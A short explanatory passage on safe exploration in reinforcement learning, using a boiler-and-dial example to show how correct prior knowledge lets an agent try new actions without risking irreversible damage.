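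For example, suppose a boiler breaks permanently above 100 degrees, and the agent knows that notch 1 on the dial is safe and that each further notch raises the temperature by at most 5 degrees. If notch 1 gives 80 degrees, notch 2 can't give more than 85, so the agent can try it. If notch 2 gives 84 degrees, notch 3 can't give more than 89. The agent can continue until the reading passes 95, when it has to stop even if the next notch would do no harm.

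Without the rule about the notches, the agent couldn't be sure that notch 2 wouldn't break the boiler. A very rich hypothesis class contains a hypothesis of this kind for almost every action the agent hasn't tried, so the agent may never get beyond the actions it started with. The designer can avoid this by giving the agent partial knowledge like the 5-degree rule, but that knowledge has to be correct from the start. An agent can discover that a rule about rewards is false and recover, but it may discover that a rule about safety is false only by breaking the boiler.
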